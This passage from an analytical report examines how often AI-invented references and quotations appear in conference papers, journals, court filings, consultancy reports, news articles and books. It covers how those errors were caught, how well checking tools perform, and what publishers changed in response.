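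Finally, a correctly cited work may not support the claim, as when one of the DeepFact reports credited a correlation to positive emotions alone. Only someone who reads the source can find this kind of error. The DeepFact experts spent roughly 17 minutes on a first check of each claim, although they could search beyond the cited work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider misused sources more common than invented ones, but the large counts of faulty references don't include misused sources.

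### Conference papers

Three to five reviewers read each NeurIPS paper. After the 2025 conference, GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. All but four of these papers had only one or two invented references. Ansari classified 66 of the 100 as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details.

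In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software checked the titles of references to papers in the field's main archives against several databases and flagged 2,950 papers with at least one doubtful reference. The researchers looked up the doubtful references by hand and confirmed an invented or badly garbled one in 20 of 7,236 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 of 10,606 from 2025 (2.6%). These counts are minimums, because the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and did not check most references to other publishers. Nine out of ten papers that the software flagged were false alarms.

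*GhostCite* (2026) found invalid references in 604 of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, or 1.1%. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed that 30 of 464 suspect references in computing education were invented. At the field's SIGCSE conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) give the highest figure for NeurIPS. In *Phantom References*, they estimate that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented or credited to substantially wrong authors. That is over four times GPTZero's share, even though GPTZero also counted papers with only one such reference.

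A small false-alarm rate could produce the one-in-twenty figure. If software wrongly rejected 1% of references at random, about 6% of papers with 40 real references would have two or more rejections. False alarms probably don't explain the whole result, because Russinovich and colleagues found increases at several conferences after ChatGPT's release and some papers with five or more failures. But the figure is less reliable than a count in which people confirmed every case.

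Automatic counts can greatly overstate how many references are fabricated. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on AI were fabricated. When the study was redone from the papers' source files, the rate was about 0.14%. Most of the supposed fabrications came from errors in extracting and classifying the references.

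### Journals

The largest audit of journals appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. Topaz and colleagues examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, according to the summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The audit does not establish that a language model invented each reference, since commercial "paper mills" and deliberate fraud could also be responsible.

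Zhao and colleagues analyzed 111 million references from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. They measured the share of references whose titles they could not find in any database. This share was stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as the normal rate of matching errors and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive for social science and law. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

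The *Lancet* audit checked 97.1 million references in biomedical journals and found about 0.004% of them fabricated, a rate more than 60 times lower than the excess in PubMed Central. The difference is probably mainly because the audit tested only references with a DOI or PubMed number, though the periods also differ. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the audit would have missed many invented references.

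Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references. They report that 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived journal review and editing. The survival rate for invented references would be lower if some of the unmatched ones were real works that databases had missed, because nobody had reason to remove those.

### Court filings

A lawyer is responsible for the citations in a filing, and the opposing side and the judge can look them up. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, usually citations to nonexistent cases. Its entry for the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten instances of fabricated case law from a lawyer who used ChatGPT.

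The database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a legal technology company, reports that the database had 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

These numbers measure something different from the conference counts. Charlotin, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes the database as covering court decisions, not the larger number of filings with fake citations, so a case enters only after somebody has caught the error. The total shows how often lawyers and people representing themselves failed to remove invented citations that a court later dealt with, but not how many invented ones the courts missed or what share of all filings contained one. Part of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking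 more often.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth 440,000 Australian dollars. The department published Deloitte's report, which was dated 4 July 2025.

Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors, according to SightsIn Plus' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI errors*. Business Now's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government* says that Rudge cross-checked the citations. Emails released by DEWR show that a journalist then asked the department about works attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, including a supposed book on Centrelink, the welfare agency. A few days after the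 first newspaper article, the journalist also asked about court cases cited in the report.

Deloitte admitted using AI and revised the report. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes, and reported that the original also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte refunded $97,587, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a statement from the Greens, an Australian political party.

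Deloitte and the department said the errors did not affect the report's findings. That may be true, but readers could not have confirmed it from the references provided. The case became public because a specialist took an interest in the subject, so it is weak evidence of how many other consultancy reports contain invented references.

### Whether the reviewers looked

Ansari argues that invented references get past reviewers because they combine several kinds of deception, such as a plausible title and a working link. This assumes that reviewers examined them. One reference in a NeurIPS paper gave its author as "Firstname Lastname" and said that the link was still "to be updated". Anyone who read that entry would have noticed the problem, so the reviewers probably never read it. (Ansari reports that every reference combined two kinds of deception, but the method guaranteed this result by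 assigning each reference two categories.)

Reviewers can reasonably say that their job is to judge a paper's ideas and results, not to audit its bibliography. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' collection had 39 references. Looking up every title would take about 40 minutes at a minute each, and checking what the sources say would take about 11 hours at the DeepFact experts' pace. If reviewers didn't attempt either task, these cases don't show how well people can recognize a fake reference.

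This reply fits most of the evidence, but some reviewers did check references. The NeurIPS board said it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, which is less than asking them to look up every reference (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). At ACL 2026, reviewers found many nonexistent references, and the organizers rejected the papers that contained them. The organizers then ran software on the final versions of accepted papers and had experts confirm what it flagged. According to ACL's statement, they found more than 100 further papers with nonexistent references and rejected those too. Some of these references could have been added after review, when authors prepared the final versions.

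We can't calculate human reviewers' recall from any of these cases because nobody recorded which references the reviewers looked up. The cases suggest that teaching reviewers to recognize fakes would achieve little unless someone was also assigned to search for each title.

Authors have less excuse, since they chose the references. In a survey with 94 valid responses, *GhostCite* found that 41.5% of researchers copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. Even careful copying can introduce a fake reference. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper that was listed in Google Scholar and that other authors had also cited.

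The NeurIPS board argued that a faulty reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, because an author might have described a real work to a language model and asked for a formatted entry. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critical blog post, asks what a fake reference implies about the rest of a paper. That depends on the fault, since someone who gets a coauthor's name wrong may still have read the work. But if the work does not exist, nobody can have checked the claim against it, though the claim could still be true and the paper's own results could be sound.

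### Whether readers open the citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one or five. The citations were relevant web search results for some participants and links taken at random from other people's questions for others.

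Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random citations raised it by 0.27 points less.

Ding and colleagues give good evidence that relevant citations raise trust, but only weak evidence for their conclusion that random ones do too. The estimated gain from random citations was only 0.39 − 0.27, or about 0.13 points. The standard error of each estimate was about 0.09, so the gain could be due to chance. The analysis also treated the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

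Its clearest finding is that participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Hovering over the citation number to see the web address counted as checking, so even these participants may not have read a source. People who checked also tended to trust the answer less, either because doubt made them check or because they disliked what they saw. Participants had little at stake, since they had chosen the questions themselves and were paid two dollars regardless.

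*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied preferences on a public website where users asked questions and compared answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search. Over seven weeks, the study collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. It used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how differences between two answers change the odds that users will prefer one of them. A difference of d in a feature with coefficient β multiplies those odds by e^(βd).

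Users tended to prefer answers with more citations (β = 0.21). For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim. An increase of one unit on the study's normalized scale raised an answer's odds of being preferred by about 34% for supporting citations (β = 0.29) and 31% for irrelevant ones (β = 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

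Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Users also preferred longer answers, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to them for other reasons. Votes don't show whether anyone opened a source. Still, if users had routinely compared claims with the cited pages, irrelevant citations should have done noticeably worse than supporting ones.

### What automatic checks leave behind

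Software can do the check that reviewers skip, and in one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans it cost about four cents per paper. But Badalova and Mayr found that current tools still need a person to review their results. They tested five tools on 104 references from three documents, and 33 of the references had problems ranging from wrong details to works they could not verify.

| Tool | Faulty references found, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 |
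|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

No tool had a precision much above 50%, even though nearly a third of the references were faulty. In ordinary papers, where perhaps 1% of references are faulty, a tool that performed like RefChecker would raise about 50 false alarms for every real error. Users can reduce the false alarms by ignoring minor discrepancies. Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, counted only missing works and seriously wrong author lists, and their scans usually flagged fewer than 1% of references.

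Databases can also lead a tool to accept an invented work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but are cited in other papers. As more authors cite such a work, a simple search is more likely to return it as genuine.

Tools that compare titles and authors cannot check whether a real source supports the claim. They may even remove a useful warning, because an invented reference shows that the author did not check that source. An author who uses software to replace it with a real work on the same topic may still not have read anything. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* proposes that journals require authors to explain, in a separate note, how their sources support a few key claims. Reviewers would still have to read those sources, but they would know which ones to read and what to look for.

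## AI-written errors published by newsrooms and book publishers

Many invented references got through peer review because nobody looked them up. News organizations and book publishers usually have an editor who reads each text before it appears, and when an error is published anyway, they sometimes explain how it happened. Tobitt (2026) collects such cases in *AI in journalism* for Press Gazette, a British trade magazine about the news industry.

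### Drafts that editors had revised

Between November 2022 and January 2023, the technology site CNET published 77 short personal finance explainers drafted by an in-house AI tool. According to CNET, editors outlined the articles, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication. One article, "What Is Compound Interest?", incorrectly stated that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest, compounded annually, would earn $10,300 in the first year. The correct figure is $300.

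The saver would have $10,300 at the end of the year but would have earned only $300. The mistake is in the word "earn". The multiplication (10,000 × 1.03) is right, so an editor would not have caught the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

*CNET Publishes AI-Written Articles* (Fogden, 2023) reprints CNET's correction, which covers five errors in the article. Two consecutive examples got the interest wrong in the same way, and the correct figure in the second, with daily compounding, was $304.53. The article also confused two ways of quoting an annual rate, misstated how often one-year certificates of deposit compound, and gave the wrong monthly payment for a car loan, which anyone with a loan calculator could have checked.

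Reporters at the news site Futurism revealed that CNET was using AI to write stories and later found errors in one of them, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. CNET then audited all 77 stories and corrected 41 of them (53%), according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*.

CNET said that a small number of the 41 stories needed substantial correction and that others had faults such as incomplete company names or transposed numbers. A handful had wording too close to that of other publications, because an editor had misused the plagiarism checker or the checker had missed it. The audit is unusual because it covered every story in the experiment. It shows how many stories still needed correction after the first edit, but not how many errors that edit removed. When Vice asked about changes to the process, CNET replied that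 it was looking for more inaccuracies that editors had missed, "as humans make mistakes, too".

McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, has an AI tool that rewrites finished stories for different audiences. The company told staff that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". *Erroneous AI* (2026), from the Columbia Journalism Review, describes the tool's rewrite of a Bee story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. One sentence conflated the experiences of different women, and the reporters behind the original story missed the mistake when they reviewed the rewrite.

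They probably knew the facts better than anyone else in the newsroom. But if the details all came from their own reporting, each would have looked familiar, and only the combination was wrong. People who know about Noah similarly miss the wrong name in the question about Moses. In McClatchy's milder account, an executive said that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor later thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement.

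### Summaries of a few lines

In January 2025, the financial news agency Bloomberg began putting AI-written bullet points at the top of its articles. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of these summaries, the New York Times reported. In one case, an article about President Trump's planned tariffs on cars was correct, but the bullet points above it gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards and that its journalists could remove any that didn't.

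If Bloomberg published 1,000 summaries a day, the other 1% would be ten a day, or several hundred by late March, far more than the three dozen or so corrections. But a summary can fall short of a standard without being false, and journalists may have removed some of the bad ones before readers saw them. The 99% figure also presumably doesn't account for errors that nobody noticed, so it doesn't measure how well the summaries were checked.

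The Daily Beast, an American news site, used AI to write "cheats", which are 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the site's guardrails on the experiment. The summary's length was probably not why the error was missed, since a person can read 150 words in about 40 seconds, though checking them against the full story takes longer.

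### Summaries that became quotations

On 14 April 2026, the New York Times published an article by its Canada bureau chief about Prime Minister Mark Carney winning a majority. The article quoted a March speech in which the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, supposedly said that the "turncoats" who had left the Conservatives for Carney's party should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". The quotation also ran on page A7 of the print edition, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

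The New York Times attributed to Poilievre a statement he never made. A Times spokesperson told Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like a transcript but was actually the AI's own summary. In an editors' note, the Times faulted the reporter for not verifying the tool's output.

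The Times replaced the quotation with one from a speech in April, in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. In the false quotation, he demanded that such members resign the same night. This sounded like something an opposition leader might say, so an editor had little reason to question it. The tool had supplied a link to the video, but checking the quotation required watching it.

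A reader named Iris searched Poilievre's March speeches, did not find the remark, and replied to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky on 15 April. The Times corrected the article 16 days later and blamed the delay on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly.

The technology site Ars Technica had a similar case earlier in 2026. According to Tobitt, its senior AI reporter was working while ill and tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from an engineer's blog post. The tool would not process the post, so the reporter pasted it into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase in the notes, and published it as the engineer's words. In both cases, an AI paraphrase of a real source was published as a direct quotation. Such a quotation can be fairly close to what the person thinks, so it is hard to recognize as false without the original wording.

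### A book after five rounds of editing

The longest text with a documented failure is Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, which is about how AI changes what people believe. Rosenbaum (2026) gives his account in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*. He used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. The manuscript went through five editorial rounds with more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders challenged citations. The published book still contained 26 faulty quotations.

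Five days after publication, in May 2026, a New York Times reporter asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Two days later, the Times reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it. Rosenbaum quotes Swisher correctly in the new edition and confirmed the wording with her.

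Rosenbaum says the editing removed easily seen errors, such as dead links, false DOIs and quotations with no source, while some of "the errors that read cleanly survived". This explanation fits the laboratory finding that people rarely notice a wrong detail that suits its context. But Rosenbaum has an interest in making the errors seem hard to catch, and nobody has tested the explanation against the manuscript.

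The editing figures are also weak evidence that the quotations were checked, since a tracked change may be only a comma and an editor can improve the text around a quotation without looking it up. Rosenbaum adds that the AI "fixed" some quotations during the editing. If so, it could have altered a quotation after an editor had confirmed it. Quotations therefore need to be checked after the last AI edit, even if someone checked them carefully before.

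A book can contain more errors than an article, but this case doesn't show that the book's length made each error harder to find. Editors at The Times also missed a single false quotation in a news story the paper published.

### Texts that nobody checked

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a 64-page supplement called "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer". Its reading list named 15 books by real authors, but more than half of the books did not exist, as the writer, Marco Buscaglia, confirmed to Fortune (2025). One of the fake titles was *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende, according to 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the same supplement.

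Buscaglia had used AI and, in this case, had not checked the results. King Features, owned by the publisher Hearst, sold the supplement to newspapers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Sun-Times's owner said it had not reviewed the supplement and had never reviewed inserts from King Features, mainly because they came from another newspaper publisher. Buscaglia told NPR (*How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*) that newspapers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate".

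The reading list is the most famous of these cases, but it is among the least informative about human detection because the newspaper didn't read the text. The case does show how a text can pass through several companies, each assuming that an earlier one has checked it.

A few published articles contain text that any attentive reader would have rejected. In May 2026, a Telegraph article about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping included a paragraph, apparently from a chatbot, that offered two extra subheadings to "maintain that authoritative, broadsheet pace". Marie Claire Australia published a chatbot's remark that a new version of a passage felt "tighter and more magazine-style". Rosenbaum's explanation can't account for such obvious errors. Either nobody read the final version, or someone read it with very little attention. Tobitt reports that the Telegraph removed the paragraph shortly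 after publication and declined to comment. Marie Claire's publisher said that using AI to refine wording was within its policy.

### How the errors came to light

The table shows who first noticed the false content in six cases.

| Publication | Who noticed | How |
|---|---|---|
| CNET's finance articles | Reporters at Futurism | They were already investigating CNET's use of AI |
| Summer reading list | A book podcaster | They saw books that the named authors had not written |
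| New York Times article on Carney | A reader | They searched for the speech |
| *The Future of Truth* | A New York Times reporter | They asked for the source of a quotation |
| Dutch *Harper's Bazaar* article on the best books of 2024 | A novelist on the list | They recognized that the plot of their own book was wrong |
| Blog by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive | A journalist at the Dutch paper NRC | They tried to verify the quotations |

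These people either knew the subject or looked something up, and none is known to have noticed an error because a sentence read badly. The reading list reached a large audience after the novelist Rachael King posted it on Bluesky, according to Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025). eWeek reports that journalists at The Atlantic later found invented quotations, experts and citations elsewhere in the supplement. Readers who know Allende's novels can spot an unfamiliar title, but few readers know whether a named expert on summer trends exists.

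In several cases, noticing one error led to the discovery of many more. CNET began its audit after finding one faulty story and ended up correcting 41. The inquiry into Rosenbaum's book began with one quotation, and the total reached 26. Vandermeersch realized in late 2025 that two posts contained AI-generated quotations but did not correct them. The NRC journalist found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts (28%). Vandermeersch had based the quotations on AI summaries, "trusting they were accurate".

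One known error can therefore be a poor guide to how many a text contains, but newsrooms that look for more don't always find them. Ars Technica checked its reporter's recent work and found no other problems. The New York Times found none in earlier reviews by a freelancer whose AI tool had copied material from a Guardian book review.

### Fake authors and undisclosed AI use

Some of the deceptions on Press Gazette's list were discovered through evidence outside the text. In April 2026, the Mississippi Free Press ran an opinion column on the gig economy. Its editor saw nothing unusual in the column and became suspicious only when the author sent an invoice in a different name. The social media links in the author's emails were dead or had never existed, and the author's photograph was AI-generated. The editor then checked recent submissions and found more AI-generated columns from fake authors,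 none of which had run.

In 2025, Wired published a story by a freelancer calling themselves Margaux Blanchard, who made an unusual request for payment. Wired concluded that the story was an AI fabrication and admitted that it had not been properly fact-checked.

In 2026, someone posing as the British journalist Caroline Williams sold an article to Science magazine. The editors found out three months after publication, when they saw the real Williams warning other editors online. The real Williams, who had seen the original draft, called it "dry, clunky and badly written". Science's editors worked on it for several rounds until they could publish it, apparently without taking the clumsy writing as a reason to doubt its author.

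Science said it had found no specific errors in the article, although two of the quotations had appeared in earlier stories by other writers. A fake author or undisclosed use of AI is a reason to check a text, but the text may still be accurate. The Financial Times added a note to a column by the economist Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to condense a draft, which the paper forbids. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles by a contributor who said they had used ChatGPT for tasks such as proofreading and suggesting subheadings. The Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying it expressed his genuine opinion. Each complaint was about how the author had produced the text and did not require anyone to find a false statement in it.

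Heavy use of AI can still leave less time for checking. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles published under one name on the business site Quartz in a single day. Over an eight-hour day, that would leave about nine minutes per article for all work, including any fact-checking. The count does not show whether the articles contained more errors than usual.

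### What the cases leave out

The published cases come from an unknown total, and some errors leave no public record even when someone notices them. The Sacramento Bee removed its disputed sentence without issuing a correction, and the case is known only because the Columbia Journalism Review heard about it.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much AI text newspapers publish. The researchers ran an AI detector called Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. It classed about 9% of them (roughly 17,000) as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found that only five disclosed AI use.

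The 9% figure measures AI use, not accuracy, and the detectors behind it make mistakes. Press Gazette's list is short by comparison, with only a few dozen entries from several countries over nearly four years. This could be because most AI-assisted articles are accurate or because hardly anyone checks them, and these figures can't show which.

Human journalists also publish errors, and those attract less attention. Cyca mentions a story from early 2026 that misstated the size of a new protected area in Canada. The mistake came from the official press release, and the outlet ran a correction. Such an error would not appear on Press Gazette's list, because no AI was involved.

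*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) covers 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 concerned a wrong word, such as "Washington State" for "Oregon State" or "sales" for "operating profit". Another 79 concerned a wrong number, 30 a longer phrase, and four a grammatical error.

The researchers then sorted 620 hallucinated answers from two test collections into the same categories. Three kinds of mistake made up 49 of the newspaper's 234 corrections (21%) but only one of the 620 hallucinations. These were mix-ups between Japanese characters that sound the same, numbers of the wrong magnitude ("two tons" for 20,000 tons), and wrong units ("per barrel" for "per gallon"). The language models more often gave a wrong figure with the right number of digits, or a different person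 of the same kind, such as another former prime minister.

If this difference holds for news articles, some human errors should be easier to spot, because a figure of two tons may look absurd when the correct one is 20,000. But the comparison has weaknesses. The hallucinations were answers to questions, and researchers had deliberately induced the errors in the larger collection. The Nikkei errors had also all got past editors. Their largest category was wrong names, which shows that people make plausible substitutions too. The study gives no error rate per article, and neither it nor the published cases can show whether AI-assisted articles contain more errors than others.

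### What publishers changed

Many publishers responded with rules about disclosure or sourcing. CNET made its AI notice visible without hovering over the byline and said it was adding steps to flag possible misinformation. In June 2023 it announced that no story would be produced entirely by an AI tool, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023). The Sun-Times now requires licensed material to meet the newspaper's editorial standards and labels it as third-party content. King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia.

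Others tightened their checks on contributors. The Ottawa Citizen had published three opinion pieces by an apparently invented terrorism expert. It now accepts new opinion writers only if they live in Ottawa or often spend time there, and agree to meet a staff journalist and pose for a photograph. These rules should stop most fake authors, but they would not have stopped the false Poilievre quotation, which came from the Times's own bureau chief.

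Ars Technica's new rule targets false content more directly. Its reporters may not use AI to generate, extract or summarize material that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. Such a rule would have covered both its own case and the Times's, and it doesn't require editors to spot invented quotations by reading them. But it depends on reporters following it. Ars Technica already had a written AI policy when its reporter published the false quotations, and King Features had one when it sold the reading list.
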